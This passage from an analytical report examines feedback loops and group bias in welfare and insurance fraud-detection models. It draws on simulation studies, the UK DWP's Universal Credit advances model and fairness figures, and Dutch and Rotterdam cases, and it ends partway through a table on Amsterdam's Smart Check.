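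Relative group size also affects whether a bias persists. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models unprejudiced employers who each hire the most promising candidate and learn from one another's past hires. The groups are equally skilled, but employers must learn separately how to interpret each group's qualifications. If early hires lead employers to underestimate a minority's skill, they seldom hire its members and so learn little more about them. Komiyama and Noda find that this "perpetual underestimation" occurs frequently in the model even when one group is only slightly larger than the other, whereas employers learn enough without intervention when the groups are equal in size.

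If a fraud model underestimates the risk in a small group, that group could escape checks that a larger one has to undergo, though the small group's underpaid members would lose out.

### Always checking the highest scores

Real models score individual claims on many features instead of comparing two group averages. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) ask whether an insurer that updates such a model after each investigation will eventually learn the truth. They call a selection strategy consistent if the insurer's beliefs concentrate on the correct values as investigations accumulate.

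In their main simulation, each claim has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The probability of fraud is

P(fraud) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two features. Both true weights are 1. The insurer starts with a guess of 2 for the first and 1 for the second, is equally unsure about both, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each investigation.

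Their first result is that the insurer can update its beliefs as if it had picked the claims at random, provided that its choices depend only on earlier results and the recorded features capture everything relevant to the selection. This requirement corresponds to the independence condition for selective labels. But updating correctly does not help if the investigated claims are too similar.

An insurer that always investigates the highest-scoring claim picks one with both features equal to 1 every time, so it can learn only the sum of the weights. After enough investigations, it knows that such claims are fraudulent 88% of the time, which means that θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. Weights of 1 and 1 fit this, but so do 2 and 0, so the insurer's estimate depends on its initial guess. If it starts with 2 and 1 and adjusts both equally until they add up to 2, it ends with 1.5 and 0.5.

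| Claim | True probability of fraud | Probability with weights 1.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both features equal to 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Only the first feature equal to 1 | 73% | 82% |
| Only the second feature equal to 1 | 73% | 62% |

The model is exactly right about every claim the insurer investigates, but wrong about the others in the direction of its original bias. More investigations of the same kind will not correct these errors. Revelas and colleagues simulated 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each and found that the estimates settled on wrong values.

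They propose drawing claims at random with probability proportional to their scores, so that a claim scored at 40% is four times as likely to be picked as one scored at 10%. In the simulations, this method selected varied claims and the estimates settled on the true weights. They conjecture that a strategy is consistent if the features of the investigated claims keep varying enough to separate the weights. Specifically, the average of *XX*′ over those claims, where *X* is the list of a claim's features, must approach a fixed invertible matrix. They have not proved this conjecture, or that their random strategy is consistent.

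The simulation also differs greatly from a benefits agency's situation because even its least suspicious claim has a 50% chance of fraud. When errors are rare, drawing every case with probability proportional to its score finds far fewer of them than checking the highest scores. In the 100,000-claim example, with the risks in the four score bands used earlier, 1,000 claims drawn this way would include about 82 wrong ones, compared with 300 among the top 1,000. An agency would more likely reserve a small part of its checks for learning.

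### Training on the model's own flags

The examples so far assume that someone investigates each flagged case and records the right result. Some organisations skip the investigation. A bank that rejects a suspicious application never learns whether it was fraudulent, but may still label it "fraud" in its training data. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when developers retrain a model on such labels.

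The researchers used more than 500,000 online account applications to a large bank, collected over eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. They trained the first model on three months of data, set its threshold on the fourth month so that it would flag 5% of legitimate applicants, and tested it on the fifth. They then moved forward a month and trained a new model, for four rounds in total. From the second round on, the "fraud" label covered everything that earlier models had flagged, plus the fraud those models had missed, which is discovered after an account is opened. The final tests used the real labels.

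The labels deteriorate quickly because fraud is rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 legitimate ones adds 4,950 false "fraud" labels. Even if every real fraud is labeled correctly, 83% of the "fraud" labels are wrong.

Among legitimate older applicants, the share flagged rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last, though the developers in this experiment would have believed that each new model still flagged only 5% of legitimate applicants. Among legitimate younger applicants, the share ended at 15%. (The paper also prints 15% as their starting rate, but this does not fit the threefold rise it reports and is probably a misprint.) The threshold is a likely explanation. Once legitimate applicants of a certain kind carry the "fraud" label, flagging similar people no longer counts as a mistake, so the model can flag them and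 still flag another 5% of everyone else.

When the developers set separate thresholds for the two age groups to equalise their measured error rates, the real rates still tended to diverge, because the measured rates were calculated from false labels. Dropping older training data brought the measured rate closer to the real one but seemed to widen the gap between the age groups.

Wrong labels do not always harm the group that receives them. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) labelled innocent members of one group as fraudulent until the group appeared to have twice the other's fraud rate. The models then flagged its innocent members more often. In another test, one group really had twice the fraud rate, and the researchers relabelled some of its frauds as legitimate until the recorded rates matched.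 The models' error rates then tended to become equal across the groups.

Most benefits agencies should have less of this problem than the bank, because caseworkers examine flagged claims and clear many of them. In the earlier example of reviewers who leaned towards confirming flags, only about one in five positive labels was false. The risk is higher where reviewers confirm flags without looking closely, or where the agency records fraud because a claimant did not reply.

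### When the loop weakens or does not appear

Suppose the agency in the two-group example uses 50 checks a year on randomly chosen claims, half of them in group B. After four years it has checked another 100 claims in B and found about 10 wrong, so its estimate for B rises from 8% to 9%. The random checks slowly correct the estimate, but they may not equalise the number of checks each group gets. If the agency sends all its other checks to the group with the higher estimate, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to decide which group gets them.

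Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated how much fresh data can limit a loop when a model labels part of its own training data. Suppose that each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can exceed the bias in its training data. Then, however many rounds follow,

total added bias ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*

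The limit is 2δ if people label half of the new examples and 10δ if they label one in ten. If they label none, the formula gives no limit. The result applies to examples drawn from the same population each time, such as photographs that people tag online. An agency would therefore need to draw its *m* cases at random rather than count extra reviews of flagged claims.

**Labels from independent sources.** A feedback loop arises only if the model's selections influence the labels. If the agency gets its labels from another source, for example by matching every claim against payroll records, it learns about flagged and unflagged claims alike. Such sources can still be biased. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. The models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims rarely reported crimes, even though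 patrols had no influence on the data.

**Scores that vary within groups.** Suppose a model scores everyone in group B two points too low. If the scores depend only on the group, no one in B may ever reach the threshold for a check. If other features matter too, some people in B will score high enough to be checked, and the agency will find slightly more errors among them than the model predicted. If the model has a single adjustment for group B, retraining on these results can raise all of B's scores. Retraining a more flexible model might correct only the high ones.

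This is why learning sometimes works without deliberate experiments. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that a decision-maker who always chooses what currently looks best learns well in the long run when there are two options and people's characteristics vary enough. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) finds that, with enough diversity, this approach comes close to the best possible results. In both papers, the decision-maker picks an option for each person and observes how it turns out, whereas an agency learns nothing about the claims it leaves unopened. An agency should therefore be slower to rely on natural variety. In the simulation by Revelas and colleagues, the insurer kept choosing the same kind of claim even though the claims varied widely.

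An agency that never retrains its model on investigation results can still treat a group unfairly for years, but those results do not make the model worse. The IRS models trained only on tax returns have no such feedback loop. Officials can still create one by hand if they write new selection rules to match what last year's investigations found.

Retraining on a model's own predictions isn't always harmful. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) analyses a setting in which a model relabels its training set and a second model trained on the new labels makes fewer errors. But the training set in that setting is fixed, so the first model does not decide which cases get a label.

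### Evasion and real changes in behaviour

Suppose group A accounts for 60% of recorded fraud when an agency introduces a model, and 70% three years later. A feedback loop could cause this increase without any change in actual fraud. Fraud in group A might also have become more common, or fraudsters in group B might have learned what the model flags and adapted, so that the agency catches fewer of them.

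Pombal and colleagues simulated this last possibility with the same bank data. They added two artificial features that made fraud easy to spot in one group in the training data but were useless in the later test data, as if that group's fraudsters had changed their methods. The best models caught less fraud than expected and treated the groups less equally. They had relied so heavily on the two features that they failed to learn other useful signs of fraud. The researchers did not retrain the models, so a feedback loop could not have caused these results, but someone comparing results before and after the change could easily have suspected one.

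Checks can also change behaviour. In the Los Angeles trial, at the usual amount of patrol time, crime fell by an average of 7.4% when officers followed the algorithm's maps and 3.5% when they followed the analysts'. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. If benefit checks deter people in a similar way, the error rate in a heavily checked group could fall from 10% to 7%. The agency in the two-group example would then end its one-sided checking and turn to group B, whose estimate is still 8%. By then, people in B might have become careless because nobody checked them, which would make the difference between the groups real.

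Random checks repeated over several years would help distinguish these explanations. If the feedback loop is the only cause, the error rates in the random samples will stay the same while the recorded totals diverge. If behaviour has changed, the error rates in the samples will change too. If fraudsters in B have learned to avoid being flagged by the model, the samples will come to contain more wrong claims with low scores. The checks would still miss fraud that also deceives the caseworkers.

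## The UK model for Universal Credit advances

The DWP retrains its model for Universal Credit advances on caseworkers' decisions about earlier requests, so the model's flags influence the next version. Caseworkers also review some requests the model rated low-risk, which could curb a feedback loop. The department withholds most of the technical details, but its published figures are enough to put a rough limit on how much the model catches.

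### Advances and the fraud that led to the model

An advance is a loan against a claimant's first Universal Credit payment, which takes five weeks to arrive. The claimant can borrow up to the estimated amount of that payment, and the department recovers the loan from later payments. Almost half of all Universal Credit recipients have deductions for debts, including advances, according to the Institute for Government (2026), a think tank. In 2024–25 the department paid out £0.8 billion in advances, averaging about £570 each.

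Fraud became a serious problem soon after claimants could apply online. By the end of 2019, the department had identified 97,780 suspected cases. The National Audit Office put the potential loss at between £98 million and £147 million, assuming an average advance of £1,000 or £1,500.

The DWP's data protection impact assessment, available in heavily redacted form, gives a slightly different history, with a face-to-face check on every advance before the pandemic and a spike in fraud when those checks lapsed. The lapse can't fully explain the fraud, because the 97,780 suspected cases all date from before the pandemic. Either the face-to-face checks missed a lot of fraud or the department had not required them throughout.

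According to the same assessment, the department trained an early version of the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had judged to be advances fraud or not. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* similarly describes the training data as historical claimant data and fraud referrals. An investigator's finding is probably a more reliable label than a caseworker's quick decision. But claims normally reach an investigator only if somebody suspects fraud, so this version would have learned little about the frauds nobody suspected.

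The department recognised part of this risk. It warned in its assessment that the historical data may contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes", and listed testing and fairness measures as the remedy. Its data protection advisers asked for continuous testing to check that bias had not developed over time. Such testing needs outcomes from requests the model did not flag as well as from those it did.

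### The 2025 fairness assessment

The department first analysed the live model's fairness in early 2024 and withheld the results, saying that publishing them would help fraudsters. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

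In July 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions published a fuller assessment, covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups using two ratios. The referral ratio is the share of a group's requests that the model flagged, divided by the same share for a comparison group. The confirmed-referral ratio does the same for the hit rate, which is the share of flagged requests that a caseworker then refused. The department calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

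| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Confirmed-referral ratio | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
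| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The last column, which is not in the assessment, shows how often a request from each group was flagged and then refused, relative to the comparison group.

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers refused a much smaller share of the older group's flagged requests. The imbalance is therefore larger among claimants who had done nothing wrong. For example, if caseworkers refused 20% of the younger group's flagged requests, then they refused 11.6% of the older group's, and people in the older group were 3.1 times as likely to be flagged and then cleared.

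The department rightly advises caution about the figure of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over, which is less alarming than it looks. Most people of that age can't claim Universal Credit, and those who can, for example through a younger partner, made up only 0.1% of the data.

The same figure puts an upper limit on the model's scale, which the department withholds from its transparency record. The model can't have flagged more than 100% of the oldest group, so it flagged at most 100 ÷ 49.24, or about 2%, of requests from people aged 35 to 44, the largest age group. The other ratios limit the total to about 4% of all requests, whatever the mix of ages.

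### What a "correct" referral is

The assessment describes the second measure as the share of flagged requests "confirmed to be fraudulent", but its statistical annex counts a referral as correct if a caseworker refused to pay the flagged request. Nobody has to prove fraud, and a refusal doesn't end the underlying claim for Universal Credit, which the department decides separately.

If a caseworker wrongly refuses a request, the claimant can ask again. Even if the second request succeeds, the first refusal may count as a correct referral, because the department kept only one request, chosen at random, from each claimant who made several in the year. The department did not report how many of the people it refused went on to receive Universal Credit, which would have been a useful check on the refusals.

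The definition matters most for groups whose circumstances are hard to document. If caseworkers refuse more requests from non-UK nationals because their papers take longer to verify, those refusals raise the group's confirmed-referral ratio. The group's ratio of 0.97 would then overstate how well the model did.

### How the department read the results

The department considers an outcome good if the two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. The model passed that test for claimants under 35, whom it flagged more often and whose requests caseworkers refused more often. It also passed for couples and for people who reported an illness, because both ratios were below 1. It failed for people aged 45 and over and for non-UK nationals. The National Audit Office reached the same conclusion and described those two groups as over-referred.

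This is not a good test. When the model flagged a couple, a caseworker was only about a quarter as likely to refuse the request as when it flagged a single person. For people with an illness the ratio was 0.55, slightly worse than the 0.58 for people aged 55 to 65. So flags on couples and ill people were wrong more often than flags on their comparison groups, but the department passed both groups because the model also flagged them less often.

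The published ratios for nationality don't establish whether the model over-refers non-UK nationals. If they made more requests that really were suspect, a model with a single cut-off would flag more of their requests, and caseworkers might well refuse about the same share of flagged requests in both groups. The ratios match that pattern. But they don't rule out over-referral, because refusal rates can be equal even when the model applies different standards to the two groups at the cut-off, and the outcomes are only refusals, which don't confirm that a request was suspect.

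The department says consistent ratios suggest that it flags each group in line with the prevalence of fraud in that group. But neither ratio measures prevalence, which also depends on how much fraud there is among the requests the model didn't flag. The department has outcomes for some of those requests, from its low-risk sample, and could report them by age and nationality if the sample is large enough.

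It also points out, fairly, that fraudsters lie about who they are. A fraudulent request in the name of a 60-year-old may not come from one, so a high ratio doesn't mean that older people cheat more, but genuine 60-year-olds still have to answer the extra questions.

The department could test only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others to meet its 70% minimum response rate. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". A low response rate is a good reason to distrust comparisons between groups, but the department could look for other evidence, such as a survey of a sample of flagged claimants.

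The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in the UK after Brexit, also looked into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that confidential information from the department satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and that it took no further action. This finding is compatible with the ratio of 2.27, which covers all non-UK nationals, but doesn't explain it. A model that doesn't use nationality can still flag one group more often if it uses other facts that differ between groups, such as how long someone has had a bank account or an address.

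### What retraining can and cannot correct

The department judged the concern about discrimination to be minimal and kept the model running. It also decided to retrain the model to reduce the disparities related to age and nationality, and promised to analyse the new version.

Retraining should help with age by lowering older people's scores. Caseworkers cleared many of the older people whom the model flagged, and a new model would be trained on those outcomes.

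For nationality, training a new model on the outcomes is much less likely to change the disparity. Caseworkers refused flagged requests from non-UK and UK nationals at about the same rate, so, going by the labels, the old scores seem about right for both. If the disparity shrinks anyway, it will probably be because developers changed the features, moved the cut-off or added a fairness constraint.

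Frauds that the model misses can enter the training data only through other routes, such as the low-risk sample or a referral from another fraud control. The department withholds the description of the training data from its transparency record, so the record does not show how much weight the low-risk sample has.

### The safeguards around caseworkers

Caseworkers don't see the score, so they can't defer to it. They also receive low-risk requests and referrals from other fraud controls, which makes it harder to guess why a request has arrived.

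How well this works depends on the proportion of referrals that are high-risk, which the department has not published. If it is 95 in every 100, a caseworker can reasonably assume that any referral is suspect, even without seeing a score. Caseworkers also still see the claim itself, so one who distrusts the same characteristics that raise the model's risk score will tend to confirm its flags without knowing which claims were flagged.

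Claimants whom the model flagged and a caseworker then approved waited a median of one day for their money, while people whom no control had flagged were paid the same day. The typical delay was small, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes everyone whom a caseworker refused by mistake. The National Audit Office adds that flagged claimants have to find and supply further evidence, so a group that the model refers too often has to do more of this work.

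### Is the model 2.9 times better than chance?

The department's main evidence that the model works is a comparison with a control sample, which combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". Caseworkers refuse flagged requests at 2.9 times the rate for the control sample.

If "equal proportions" means equal numbers, this result is impossible, apart from chance variation between samples. Let *h* be the share of high-risk requests that caseworkers refuse and *l* the share of low-risk ones. Half the sample would be high-risk, so:

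ratio = *h* ÷ ((*h* + *l*) ÷ 2) = 2*h* ÷ (*h* + *l*)

The ratio is 2 if caseworkers refuse no low-risk requests and lower if they refuse any, so a ratio of 2.9 would require them to refuse a negative number of low-risk requests.

The phrase probably means the department samples both groups at the same rate, for example 1% of high-risk requests and 1% of low-risk ones. It might instead draw equal numbers from each group and weight the results by each group's real size. Either way, the combined sample represents all the requests the model scores, so 2.9 is the model's hit rate divided by the base rate, which is a fair comparison with chance.

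It also allows an estimate of recall, which the department has not given:

recall = 2.9 × share of requests flagged

Since the model flagged at most about 4% of all requests, it flagged at most about 12% of the requests that a caseworker would have refused after a review (its recall).

The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, and its flags have led to about 2,300 refusals a year. The table uses a round figure of one million requests and shows how the model would perform at different flagging rates.

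| Share flagged | Requests flagged a year | Hit rate | Base rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 6% | 2% | 12% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 23% | 8% | 3% |

Even in the top row, the model would have missed about 17,000 requests a year that a caseworker would have refused. Other controls may have stopped some of these requests. The estimates are rough because the 2,300 is a three-year average, while the 2.9 is for the last of those years only.

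The department gives no margin of error for the ratio of 2.9, so it may be imprecise. If the true figures were those in the top row and the control sample contained 500 requests, caseworkers would refuse about ten of them. With so few refusals, the data would be compatible with a ratio anywhere from 1.6 to 6. A sample of several thousand would narrow that range considerably.

The model is useful even with low recall. Caseworkers review about a third as many requests for each bad one they find as they would with random checks, which spares many honest claimants a review. But this efficiency is weak evidence that the model keeps fraud in advances down.

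### Savings, and a fraud rate nobody has measured

The department's most senior official supplied some of the missing numbers after a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025) wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years because caseworkers refused about 7,000 requests. The National Audit Office had earlier reported an estimate of £4.4 million, which works out at about £630 per refusal.

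Schofield also told the committee that the department has no formal random enquiry programme to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. This seems to conflict with the fairness assessment, which describes a random sample used partly to "monitor false negatives". If caseworkers review a random sample of low-risk requests as well as the high-risk ones, the department can estimate how many requests they would refuse overall, which it needs to calculate the 2.9 figure.

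Both statements can be true, since the sample may be large enough for a rough comparison but too small for an official statistic. A caseworker's refusal is also a weaker finding than the result of a full enquiry, and the sample covers only requests that the model scored. But the same weaknesses apply to the 2.9 figure, which the department presents without such warnings.

The department infers the level of advances fraud from its wider statistics rather than measuring it directly. It estimated the loss at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and at £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that fraud could have fallen sharply, stayed the same or risen.

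The department nevertheless says the model "contributed to more than halving" the problem. The refusals account for at most about £1.6 million a year, so if losses did fall by tens of millions, nearly all of the fall came from something other than the refusals. Schofield attributes it to better controls overall. The model may also deter fraudsters who expect it to catch them, but the department offers no estimate of this, and a model that flags few requests seems unlikely to deter many people.

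It is unknown whether the model pays for itself. The department told the National Audit Office that it couldn't separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analysis, and it didn't answer when journalists asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that savings this small raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Her point is strong because the department justifies tolerating the disparities partly by the size of the fraud and the model's effectiveness against it. The savings would be even smaller if some of the 7,000 refusals were mistakes, since honest claimants would have repaid the loan.

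### The 2026 letter and parliamentary answer

In April 2026 Trendall reported that the department would describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) concerns that assessment. The letter is dated 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee published it on 3 September.

The following month, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. According to the UK Parliament record, the minister gave no figures and said only that no such model refers claims "directly" for fraud investigation. This answer is defensible if a caseworker's review is not an investigation. But the department counts the refusals that follow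 those reviews as confirmed fraud when it measures the model's success, and it had already published the three-year total of refusals.

### Targeted Case Review and the 2026 test

The advances model covers small loans at the start of a claim. Targeted Case Review, which checks existing claims, involves far more money. It grew from seven staff in February 2022 to several thousand, including about 2,600 employed by the outsourcing company TP, who can review a claim but can't decide what a claimant is entitled to. By March 2025 the department estimated that the reviews had saved £581 million, over a hundred times as much as the advances model, and hoped the savings would reach £13.6 billion by March 2030.

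Simple rules chose most of these claims and found fewer errors than the department expected. The hit rate in 2024–25 was 20%, below the expected 24%, and it had also fallen short in each of the two previous years.

Average savings per incorrect claim, however, rose from about £1,840 in 2023–24 to £2,590 in 2024–25. This supports the department's argument that the programme targets larger errors, which a hit rate doesn't reflect. But the savings include an estimate of future overpayments that the reviews prevented, so part of the increase could come from how the department calculates savings.

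A disappointing hit rate is an obvious reason to try machine learning. In 2025 the department had four more models in development. Three were meant to detect undeclared self-employment earnings, savings and partners, and the fourth was meant to help staff find and correct errors in existing claims. The model it was testing for Targeted Case Review in November 2026 may be the fourth, since it has the same purpose. IBTimes UK reported that researchers had warned of disadvantages for some claimants.

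The programme has produced a large set of possible training labels, including roughly 240,000 incorrect claims by March 2025. Rules selected most of the claims that staff reviewed, so a model trained on the results could miss the same kinds of incorrect claims that the rules miss. Including the programme's randomly chosen claims in training would reduce this risk, and the department could also use them to compare the model and the rules with random selection.

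The experience with advances suggests that the department should publish that comparison, and the results by group, before it expands the test. Big Brother Watch reports that the department's analyses of several pilot models found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. The campaign group wants the department to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. That may be too strict, because the department would need outcomes from a live trial to explain some of the disparities. A limited trial with a random comparison group could provide those outcomes.

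Other concerns are about the review itself. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes a project in which York Law School researchers have spent two years studying the programme and claimants' experiences of it. Their September 2026 report calls for a fairer process. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands for evidence had put him under "psychological strain", and that the lack of explanation made it worse. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a claimant describes repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts.

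There is no sign that the model under test selected her, but a model that doesn't take past reviews into account could make repeat reviews more common, as with the Housing Benefit scores. The department can prevent this by including past reviews as a feature or by exempting recently reviewed claims for a time. Reviewing a random few of the exempt claims would show whether the exemption lets many new errors through.

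## Welfare fraud models in the Netherlands, Sweden, France and Denmark

Journalists and watchdogs in other European countries have obtained the kind of material the DWP withholds, including a complete model file from Rotterdam and the results of random checks in Sweden. Most of this evidence shows that a model flagged some groups more often than others at a given moment. Evidence of a feedback loop is rarer, and a model can flag groups unequally from its first day without one.

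| System | Training cases | Random sample | Unequal flagging | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Past investigations, some of them chosen by the model | Yes, mixed in with the rest | Shown | Inferred |
| Amsterdam | Past investigations from the old manual process | None reported | Shown, but the direction changed | Could not arise in a single pilot |
| Sweden | The agency refuses to say | Yes, about 1,000 cases in 2017 | Shown | Possible, not shown |

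### Rotterdam, 2017–2021

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code from the city. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, then accidentally disclosed it, without the labels, in the source code of some charts.

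Rotterdam investigated a random sample of welfare recipients and ran themed investigations of particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. It also acted on anonymous tips and the model's ranking. The city confirmed that the training data included results from the random sample, the themed investigations and the investigations prompted by the model.

The training set held roughly 12,700 people, based on Lighthouse Reports' estimate that a representative set of that size would include 880 people under 27, or 6.93%. About half of the people in the training set were labelled as having broken the rules, compared with around 21% of the random sample. If a quarter of the training cases came from the random sample, about 60% of the cases selected in other ways must have been labelled as breaches.

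Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. With a base rate of 21%, that would mean a hit rate of about 32%. The city investigated about one recipient in thirty, so the model's recall would have been only 5% (1.5 × 3.3%), which means it would have missed 19 breaches in 20. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That may be slightly too harsh, because if the city drew the curve from past investigations, restriction of range probably made the model look worse than it was. Even so, such low recall would be hard to defend.

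The journalists first compared the model's scores for real groups in the training data. Then they copied the whole data set, changed one trait for everybody, and scored the copies, so that any difference had to come from that trait. They counted people as flagged if their scores were high enough to fall in the top tenth of the training data.

When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as when they set it to good. When they changed only sex, women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. Parents made up about 1.7 times their expected share of the flagged group, but most of this came from other characteristics that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. When the journalists changed only parenthood and gave everyone one child, the factor fell to 1.09. Age had the largest effect. Changing it alone moved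 the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest scoring highest.

Small effects also added up. The journalists built a profile of a migrant mother, who was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

These tests leave little doubt that the model flagged some groups more often than others. They can't show whether flags on women or people who speak Dutch poorly were wrong more often, because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes. The city had written a script to check whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status, but admitted that nobody had used the script. It says that later internal tests found bias it could not remove. It changed the list of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021.

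A feedback loop was possible in Rotterdam because the city retrained the model every year on data that included cases the model had selected. At 1,000 to 1,500 investigations a year, the model could have supplied 3,000 to 4,500 cases from 2017 to 2019, or between a quarter and a third of the training set for the version used in 2020 and 2021. But Lighthouse Reports analysed the scores of only that last version. To detect a loop, someone would have to score the same people with successive versions and find that the gaps between groups widened.

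The data on age are evidence against a feedback loop. If the model had kept sending young people to investigation and learning from the results, they should have accumulated in the training data, but it contained only 52 people under 27. The city may have left most of them out for administrative reasons. Either way, the high scores for young people can't have come from a growing number of cases against them. More likely, the model extrapolated from people who were somewhat older.

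Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that a variable such as fluency in Dutch could lead to unwanted discrimination. The city executive accepted all the recommendations in the audit office's report, *gekleurde technologie* (Rekenkamer Rotterdam, 2021). The council adopted rules for algorithms in 2022, and the city has since proposed changes to them in response to the audit, its own experience and the EU's AI Act (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

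### The Dutch tax administration's fraud list

The Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV) was a register of suspicions rather than a model. According to an internal assessment by the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, staff had used it since early 2014 to record signs of fraud, tips from third parties and requests for information. The data-protection regulator investigated the register after the administration switched it off.

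The regulator found that staff who looked into a signal generally did not record their findings in the list (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). A taxpayer could therefore be added to the list because a selection system had picked out their return, and stay there as a suspect after an official had found nothing wrong.

If officials then check listed people more often, the listing can produce the evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose 10% of returns contain a mistake each year, and officials check every return from listed taxpayers but only 5% of returns from everyone else. Over five years, a listed taxpayer has a 41% chance of being found at fault at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). An unlisted taxpayer who makes mistakes just as often has a 2.5% chance. This loop comes from the person's own record and can occur without machine learning. Recording the cleared cases would have weakened it, because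 staff could have used those records to take people off the list.

A more serious claim is that the list also fed the administration's risk models until 2019. If so, an old suspicion would have raised a new score, and the model would have learned from a column that did not distinguish cleared suspects from guilty ones. This would resemble the case of the bank whose developers labelled their own model's flags as fraud. But the regulator's finding about missing outcomes does not establish that the list fed the models, and without evidence of how the models used it, this feedback loop is unconfirmed.

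The administration used the list until February 2020, the same month a court struck down SyRI. The list was unlawful, and Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) concedes that the administration should never have used it. The regulator fined the administration a record €3.7 million, partly because the violations affected so many people for so long, according to Computable's *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022).

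The government argues in *Feitelijke vragen over brief Vormgeving tegemoetkoming FSV* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022) that being on the list doesn't automatically mean someone was harmed, and it planned to compensate people whom the registration had harmed. This is reasonable in principle, but it requires working out years later whether an official would have checked a given return if the taxpayer had not been listed, which is hard to do.

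The childcare benefits scandal, which became public in 2019, involved a separate model for choosing which parents to investigate. The authorities abandoned it after the scandal broke. Lighthouse Reports notes that the regulator and the Dutch press criticised the model for using income and whether a parent was a Dutch national. How much of the scandal the model caused is still unclear, because officials also chose parents in other ways. Using nationality as an input is evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show that the model's selections made later versions worse.

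### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and sent those above 0.56 to an investigator. The city intended it to take over the first screening from staff, who looked for applications containing errors. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The model used only 15 features, none of which was the applicant's sex or ethnic background.

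The labels, like Rotterdam's, came from past investigations. The table below shows the first version's results by nationality, which Lighthouse Reports obtained. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Hit rate | 60.4% | 66.7% |
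| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share that merited investigation | 47% | 60% |
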